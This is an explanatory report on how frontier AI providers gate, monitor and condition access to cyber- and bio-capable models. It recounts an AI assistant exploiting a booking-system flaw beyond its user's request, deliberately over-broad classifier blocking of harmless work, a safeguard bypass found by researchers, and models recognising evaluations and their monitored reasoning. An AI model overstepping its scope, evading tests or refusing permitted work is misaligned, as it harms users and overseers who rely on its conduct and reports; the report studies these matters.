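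A user's purpose is the hardest thing to verify, because nobody can observe it directly. Applicants describe their work, and the provider judges whether the description fits their record. A good record is some evidence of what a person will probably do, but it can't establish what they want from a particular request.

Providers can rely less on judging a user's purpose if the user has permission to test the target, because breaking into a system with its owner's permission is not a crime. Providers could check permission, unlike intention, but at present they mostly trust users to have it. OpenAI's users must agree to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. In-house teams applying for Anthropic's Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These promises cover every future job, including jobs that didn't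 exist when the user applied.

An AI provider could also require users to prove they control a live address before letting a model attack it. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already require similar proof, for instance by having applicants post a code on the site. This would not help with the large share of security work that has no single target, such as studying malware or looking for flaws in open source code. For that work, the provider has little evidence to judge by beyond the user's record.

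Verifying users also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions. *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* (McCann, 2026) recounts how an Australian asked an AI assistant for a place in a fully booked gym class, and the assistant exploited a weakness in the booking system to get one. The user could have passed any identity check. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the new model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

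### Biology

Biologists face the same problem, and for a time the restrictions on them were less selective. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. One of its reasons was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Without special training for the task, Mythos-class models were better than AI models built for work on proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's shell. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

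Anthropic therefore planned a second trusted access program, which would give a small number of researchers at life science organisations the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. By September some of the vetted Mythos 5.1 partners worked in life sciences. The clearances are separate, so a company that Anthropic has approved to test power grids is still subject to the ordinary biology safeguards.

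Providers have less evidence for verifying users in biology than in cybersecurity. A penetration tester can produce a letter of permission from the owner of a computer system, but nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone a new virus might infect. A university can vouch for a laboratory and a project, but the provider still has to trust the university and guess the user's purpose. Approving the wrong user could also cause far more harm than a computer break-in.

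### Regulators as gatekeepers

OpenAI and Anthropic write the admission rules and decide who meets them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that national AI safety institutes or an international standards body should run the tiers of access instead. Anyone could use simple models for learning, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger ones, with stricter checks for more capable models. Only vetted organisations could use models near the frontier, and every use would be traceable to them. The paper recommends that independent evaluators classify the models, because nobody outside verifies a developer's classification of its own models, and thresholds written into law are coarse and slow to change.

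The independence is attractive, but the proposal assigns whole systems to tiers, placing each in the highest tier that any of four criteria indicates. Fable 5 would probably be in the top tier with Mythos 5, and the public would lose access to it. Anthropic's pairing of the two models shows that a provider can offer most of a frontier model's uses to everyone and verify people only for the dangerous ones.

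Regulators could take on the narrower job of certifying people once for all providers. Today a testing firm that wants access to both companies' models has to apply to each, under different rules. A shared register would save work and give rejected applicants somewhere to appeal, though providers would still have to monitor what certified users did.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, the highest tier. If a Brazilian company applied to use the model to test Brazil's power grid, US officials would help decide whether to grant access.

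### Stolen, resold and shared access

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attackers combined software meant for red teaming with either "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to someone else's hosted model, so the provider's identity check covers the reseller but not the buyer.

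The report is poor evidence that the verified tiers have leaked. Neither Johnson nor Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, mentions any resold account with trusted access. The attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, which less powerful models can also do, and the NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. Johnson cites a CrowdStrike analyst's account of an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, in which an AI agent given very basic instructions found and exploited a database flaw within 90 minutes. The analyst also said that easily available open models such as DeepSeek's could be powerful hacking tools in the right hands.

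Trusted access can't stop attacks of this sort, because the people behind them never apply. It can keep those people from using the strongest models, the ones that find new flaws in well-defended software, but only if approved accounts are tightly controlled.

OpenAI bans the resale of Daybreak access and has required hardware security keys for individual accounts since September. GPT-6 Cyber works only from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen password is of little use elsewhere. Anthropic has focused on API keys, the codes that programs use to log in, which are easy to copy and pass on. Keys for Defense Access must expire within seven days, and Anthropic will stop accepting them for that tier on 15 December 2026. Users in the two higher tiers already have to work without API keys in Anthropic's developer console.

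An insider can misuse a model without stealing a key. For its two higher tiers, Anthropic requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls, and admits only members of the team named in the application. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all of them lose access until it is back under the limit. A cap makes it easier to work out who did something, but it won't stop an approved tester from attacking a system outside their approved work. Detecting that requires monitoring, and by default Anthropic requires everyone in the program to let it retain their data for this purpose.

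### Defenders who can't prove their standing

Every extra check also turns away some honest people. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof can get Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year and has two testers with professional certificates. It must also show public information about its services and a recent report, contract or client reference. A firm founded less than a year ago would fail the first condition, however skilled its testers. People who work alone can't apply and have to use Defense Access or Daybreak Blue instead. Even firms that qualify may have to wait, since Anthropic aims to decide on applications in two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews.

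Restricting access can harm the companies left out. In OpenAI's August announcement, the technology chief of SpecterOps, a security company with early access, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose to publish that quotation, so the result is unlikely to be typical, but even a much smaller gain would put a competitor without access at a disadvantage.

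Both companies let approved firms use the models on behalf of customers who haven't passed any checks. McCann reports that OpenAI's partners can build the models into security products and services as long as the partner keeps control of the model. Anthropic allows products with the model built in, and services in which the approved firm's staff run the model and review the finished work before handing it over. It approves each product or service separately. A clinic or a town council can get help this way if it can afford it. Researchers working alone gain much less, because they need to decide what to ask the model next, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

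## What can a provider see and stop while a model is in use?

A provider vets a customer once, but the customer may use the model for years, and most users of a public model are never vetted. To catch misuse by either group, the provider of a hosted model has to watch how people use it.

### From a request to a ban

Suppose a criminal asks a hosted model to improve a piece of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A classifier checks the request as it arrives, and often the model's answer too. It works fast enough to prevent harm but has little context. The model may also refuse because of its training.

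If the criminal gets an answer anyway, the provider may have a record of the conversation. Automated systems search these records for patterns that no single conversation shows, such as twenty new accounts each asking for a different part of the same program. Investigators read what the systems flag and try to work out who the users are and what they were doing. If they find misuse, the provider bans the accounts, uses the case to improve its safeguards, and may warn other companies or the authorities. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes roughly this sequence and adds that leads also come from partners and public sources.

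OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a tip from WhatsApp. A group based in Cambodia had used ChatGPT to create fake dating profiles, translate messages to victims and forge documents. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed identifying details to other companies and the authorities. By then the group may have been in contact with hundreds of targets, and OpenAI doesn't know how much money the victims lost.

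### Why most alarms are false

Nearly all use of a popular model is harmless, so most of the sessions that even an accurate classifier flags will be harmless too. Suppose a model has 10 million sessions, 100 of them malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It will flag 95 malicious sessions and 99,999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,050 will be correct.

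At five minutes per flag, one reviewer would need more than 8,300 hours, or over four years of full-time work, to check them all. There would also be about a thousand false alarms for every correct flag, so the reviewer could easily dismiss the correct one by habit.

Automatic blocking avoids the review but interrupts about 100,000 harmless sessions to stop 95 malicious ones. That may be worth it if the malicious users could cause a disaster and a wrongly blocked user only has to rephrase a question. Flagging this many harmless sessions would be indefensible if each flag led to a ban or a call to the police. A provider therefore needs much better evidence to close an account than to take a step that has only mild consequences for the user.

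The table shows how the result changes with a better classifier, or with a second check on everything the original classifier flags.

| Setup | Malicious sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Real flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 99,999 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 100 | 99,999 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | About 1 in 106 |
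| Original classifier plus a second check with the same error rates | 90 | 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |

Wrongly flagging fewer harmless sessions raises the share of flags that are real a great deal, while catching every malicious session barely changes it. Adding the second check helps most, though it misses five more malicious sessions. The calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to flag the same harmless requests, the second check removes far fewer false alarms.

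Anthropic monitors Claude Opus 5 in two stages, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. On every request, a probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and passes anything suspicious to a second check. This saves money because the second check, which is more expensive, runs on only a small share of the traffic.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic accepted a large number of false alarms when it released Fable 5. In a post about the model's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

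- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- **High-risk dual uses** include penetration testing and writing exploits. Security professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic blocks it on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to known defenders.
- **Low-risk dual uses** include scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
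- **Benign uses**, such as debugging and installing patches, should get through, apart from occasional mistakes.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless and low-risk requests, which it calls the "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get past the classifiers, and that the margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through and limits the damage from many jailbreaks. Someone who gets slightly past the boundary usually reaches only tasks that Anthropic blocked as a precaution, such as finding simple bugs, and still can't get an exploit.

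The margin is easier to justify because Anthropic reroutes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A programmer whom the classifier wrongly flags still gets a fairly good answer, so Anthropic can tolerate more wrong flags. Rerouting works only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability or has adequate safeguards of its own.

### One bypass and its repair

Three days after the June release, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

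Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached only the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

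The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would work against a new one. Anthropic said the new classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. If Anthropic's tests of the other models are right, programmers face these extra interruptions to keep Fable 5 from doing something that much weaker models would do for any user.

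Anthropic later relaxed the restriction. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says the September version can look for software vulnerabilities but still can't write exploits for them. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. The drop came partly from a change in what Anthropic allows, so it doesn't show that the classifiers became 60% more accurate.

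Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the biology safeguards started out even broader because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the August update cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%, mainly for everyday questions on topics such as symptoms and lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate.

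Users can complain about a safeguard only if they know it is there. At launch, Anthropic also had hidden safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop competing AI models. It made the model's answers to these requests less effective without telling the user, instead of rerouting the requests. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). A researcher who got a bad answer couldn't tell whether the idea was wrong or Anthropic had weakened the model. After criticism, Anthropic apologised and switched to visible rerouting, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*.

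### Rating a jailbreak

Amazon's finding led to export controls, while Anthropic considered it minor. The two sides had no common scale for rating such findings, nor did the rest of the industry. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has since drafted one that scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Common tools or weaker models can do the same | The output speeds up even experts |
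| Breadth: how many different attacks it helps with | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much work it takes to turn it into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can learn it | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

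The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability gets CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria. Reviewers may not lower the final level, but they may raise it, for instance if a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. The ban on lowering levels makes it harder for a company to downplay an embarrassing result, although the company still has some discretion in scoring the four criteria.

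Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. It would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. By the same logic, the Amazon finding would probably rate at or near the bottom of the scale.

The rating therefore depends on what other companies have already released. As with any measure of marginal risk, if several developers allow the same dangerous ability, each can call its own jailbreak minor by pointing to the others. The scale is still better than none, because a government that disagrees with a developer can say which of the four scores it disputes.

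### What monitoring has caught

The largest published numbers are counts of account bans. Anthropic reports banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half. Its transparency page lists 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026. This eightfold increase within half a year doesn't necessarily mean that misuse rose as much. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase, and the 2026 total also includes bans for breaking the terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country, while the August 2025 page mentions only usage policy violations.

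Users appealed 398,000 of the bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, or a little over 10% of those appealed. The share of all bans that were mistakes may be different, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal than someone who runs a thousand fake accounts, and some honest users give up without appealing.

To find known images of child sexual abuse, software compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified, so it makes very few errors. These matches produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for abuse images investigators have not yet identified.

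For cyberattacks, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that 560 (67.3%) had used AI to prepare attacks, for instance to write malware, and 54 (6.5%) had used it to move through a network they had already broken into. Anthropic rated 33% of the users as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second six. Attackers may well have become more dangerous, but better detection of serious attackers could also explain some of the increase, because Anthropic included only accounts it knew enough about to analyse.

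The individual cases show more about what monitoring fails to prevent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Before the company stopped it, the group had copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. In another case, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key belonged to a real customer, so vetting that customer more carefully would not have helped.

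OpenAI's reports are mostly about scams, hacking and propaganda. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company disrupted and reported on over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how OpenAI banned two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that wrote social media posts about American data centres and tariffs. Most of the posts drew little or no response. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, so the users had hidden their location with VPNs.

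### What the reports can't show

Threat reports cover only the misuse that a provider noticed, and usually only part of that. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases to publish and that they aren't typical. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these reports, because nobody knows how many attackers went unnoticed.

The September report found only one case of malicious use of Fable or Mythos models, in which someone illicitly used a model's answers to train another. This could mean that the safeguards work, that the people who got past them avoided detection, or that criminals had not had enough time with the models, since Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the months covered.

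Providers could get better evidence by hiring testers to run simulated attacks from ordinary-looking accounts, without warning the monitoring team, and publishing the share the team caught. They could also report how often outside tips, like the one from WhatsApp, led to accounts their own systems had already flagged. If most of the accounts were new to them, their systems are probably missing a lot.

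### When to tell the police

A provider can detect a dangerous user and still make the wrong decision about what to do. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person in British Columbia, Canada. After human reviewers looked at the account, OpenAI banned it but did not refer the user to the police. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI wrote that it had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" its rules required for a referral. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in and around the town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school, DW reports.

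OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. OpenAI also changed its rules and said it would have referred the case to the police under the new ones (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages*, 2026). In September British Columbia sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

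A ban only takes away one tool, which is often enough to stop a spammer but does little to stop a person who plans to use a gun. A lower threshold for calling the police would catch more such people, but because mass shooters are so rare, it would also send officers to many more people who were writing a crime novel or venting their anger. Human review before each referral is therefore essential, even though in this case the reviewers saw the account and decided not to refer it.

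### Retention and privacy

Later analysis needs stored records, but some business customers had contracts under which the provider stored nothing. A bank or law firm, for example, may have promised its own clients that no outsider would keep their data. Live classifiers still work under these zero-retention agreements, but the provider keeps no conversations to compare with one another later.

Anthropic ended this exemption for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it released them on 9 June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires all prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days. Nothing changed for ordinary consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Anthropic said it made the change because some attacks, including espionage and data extortion campaigns, become visible only across many requests.

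The rule limits who can read the data. By default, no employee can. A small group of approved reviewers may look at a conversation when, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and a log they can't alter records each viewing. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. These limits keep employees from browsing customers' conversations, but customers still have to trust Anthropic to follow them, and a court can order the company to hand over whatever it has stored.

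Many regulated companies found the rule hard to accept, and by September Anthropic had offered a compromise. Under its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and sends any warnings to the customer. The customer's staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the records.

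This works well when a thief has stolen a company's API key, because the company wants to know. It works much less well when the company itself is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the wrongdoer. An attacker could also use keys stolen from several companies, leaving only part of the evidence in each company's storage. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* doesn't say whether the software can combine evidence from different customers.

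The switch also left a gap, because Anthropic planned to phase in the system during the autumn, and eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until it was ready. Anthropic explained in the same announcement that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it isn't enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse. The exception is easier to defend because large, well-known companies are unlikely to be criminals, but their access keys are attractive to thieves.

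OpenAI's version lets the company learn slightly more. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previews Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions while the customer controls either the storage or the encryption keys. When it finds something, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only the category and severity. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account, so a malicious customer can't just ignore the warning. But its staff have to decide without seeing the conversation, and a customer who has done nothing wrong may need to hand over private records to prove it. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for human review.

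Both systems keep conversations away from the provider's employees, though the software still has to read everything. This may be enough for a hospital that worries about leaks, but it won't satisfy people who object to automated surveillance itself. Most individual users don't get this protection, because the new systems are for business customers.

### Misuse spread over several providers

Even complete records show a provider only what happened on its own service. Someone could plan a fraud with one company's model, write the messages with another's and make the pictures with a third, and each part might look harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers rarely stick to one platform and don't always use a single AI model. One Chinese influence operator in that report had used several models.

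Companies respond by exchanging indicators, such as email addresses, web domains and descriptions of an attacker's methods. Anthropic has also promised to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. This helps once somebody has recognised an attack, but before then no company can see all the harmless-looking parts together. Pooling every provider's records would solve this, but it would create a worse problem by putting the private conversations of more than a billion people in a single store.

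Attackers can also avoid providers altogether by running open-weight models on their own machines. OpenAI found that the Chinese strategy for such influence operations emphasises doing this with Chinese models.

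## Can training, internal use and release be made conditional on evidence?

A condition prevents a developer from training a model further, letting its own staff use it or releasing it publicly until somebody has shown that the step is safe enough. Conditions apply earlier than verification and monitoring, which start once the developer has decided to let people use the model.

### The if-then form

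Most of these conditions are if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes them as promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain safeguards must be in place. In Karnofsky's (2024) fuller version, the company also promises to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Leading AI companies made a similar pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below limits set beforehand (*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*).

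A complete commitment specifies a dangerous ability, a test for it, a required safeguard, and the decision that follows if the safeguard is missing. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes one such ability as significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

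To test for it, a developer can run the kind of trial described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and the developer compares their success rates. If 14 of 40 people succeed with the model and 4 of 40 without it, the success rate rises from 10% to 35%. With groups this small, however, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 42 percentage points, and the developer still has to decide how large a gain counts as significant.

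If the developer decides that the model has crossed the threshold, it turns to safeguards, which it also has to test. Anthropic's include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, continuous internal testing for jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the weights. If testers then find a jailbreak that gets the model to answer nearly every dangerous question, the developer can postpone the release, limit it to vetted users, block all biology questions or go ahead anyway. A framework that doesn't specify which of these the developer must do commits it to little more than testing.

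Developers can also act before a test gives a clear answer. In May 2025 Anthropic applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had the dangerous ability, though it had not shown that the model did. Such caution is sensible when the possible harm is a pandemic, but it also means that some users face restrictions on a model that may never have been dangerous.

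### Three companies' frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework based on this idea. The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a condition | Help with chemical or biological weapons, at two levels; models in sensitive roles that could sabotage them; automated research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
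| What has to follow | Planned safeguards, plus a published assessment of the remaining risk | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | A reviewed argument that the model is safe, before release and, for AI research, before large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them | Internal governance bodies |
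| What can give way | The stricter safeguards that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry | Requirements, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Security levels, which are recommendations to the whole industry |

Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company could say that its decision to hold back Mythos Preview did not stem from this policy. OpenAI has one, but it still gave selected customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which was rated Critical, the highest level.

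At all three companies, insiders make the final decision. Anthropic has added some outside checks. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that rivals' models already pose similar dangers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body meant to represent the public interest) must also approve. Anthropic must get an outside review of its periodic risk reports if the Trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

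METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on the report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Still, a reviewer who sees only the company's account can find gaps in the argument but can't find evidence that the account omits.

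A company that writes its own thresholds can also revise them. Anthropic considers research automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has probably doubled the rate of progress, so that two years' progress takes one year. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain in a year.

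In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady overall pace of progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace may well continue. But AI could then do most of a company's research without meeting the threshold, as long as other sources of progress slowed at the same time.

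### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its original policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute in Oxford. The company withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The reason given is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

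Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. In an April revision, the company added that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

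Critics think this gives up the most important part of the policy. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports on a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The statement's organisers cite the February decision. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, have criticised Anthropic for the same race.

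The critics make a strong case that Anthropic's remaining promises don't cover the situation in which a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic has promised to wait if it is far ahead or if all its rivals are careful, but neither condition holds in a close race with one careless competitor. If every developer adopted the same policy, each could cite the others as its reason to continue, and none would have to stop.

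Anthropic's argument has some merit, though. A pause by one company does little to reduce the risk from the others, and a promise its managers would abandon under pressure would have given the public false confidence. The new policy also requires Anthropic to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are equally risky. That makes the risk easier to see but doesn't reduce it. The collective action problem is really an argument for rules that bind every developer at once, and Anthropic itself says outside bodies should ideally judge whether each company's safety case is good enough.

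### What the law requires

Lawmakers have turned parts of these frameworks into legal duties. GovAI notes that the frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and its safety and security chapter sets out how developers of the most powerful models can comply with the Act.

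| | Before release | Internal use | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Assess severe risks, go ahead only if they are acceptable, and send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office | Covers risks during development, but the Act is aimed at models on the EU market | Voluntary; the Act's duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026 |
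| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time of release | The framework must cover it; large developers send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework and model reports, largely on California's pattern | Largely on California's pattern | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

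Of the three, the EU code comes closest to a real condition, because a company that signs it agrees not to proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable. The company judges the risk itself, using criteria it wrote, though the AI Office can question them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that refuses is still bound by the AI Act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

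California's SB 53 sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop. It mainly makes voluntary promises enforceable, since a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives outsiders some leverage over companies that promise a lot, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic already keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the documents in which it says it addresses SB 53's requirements.

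New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, which would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated a version closer to California's. That version gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California gives them 15 days if the incident poses no immediate danger to life.

Both state laws apply above a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

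### Do the tests measure what they should?

Conditions on training, internal use and release all rely on tests. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it cannot do something dangerous, would not do it, or would be stopped by safeguards, but each of these arguments has become harder to support.

The simplest evidence that a model was safe used to be that it couldn't do a dangerous task. If it failed an easy version of the task, it would surely fail the hard one. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releases partly by such upper limits on what a model can do, and that they are running out of tests that can establish these limits. When a model answers every question on a test correctly, the test can't show how much more it can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving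 rapidly* that METR has the same difficulty with tests of AI research skills.

The argument that a model would not do harm depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as elsewhere. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its latest evidence on this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news site's account of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem.

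A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% figure doesn't show that the results are wrong. To measure the effect of that suspicion more closely, Anthropic's investigators examine the model's internal activity during an audit and score, from 1 to 10, how far awareness of being tested shaped what the model did. A score of 6 or more means they could connect that awareness to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

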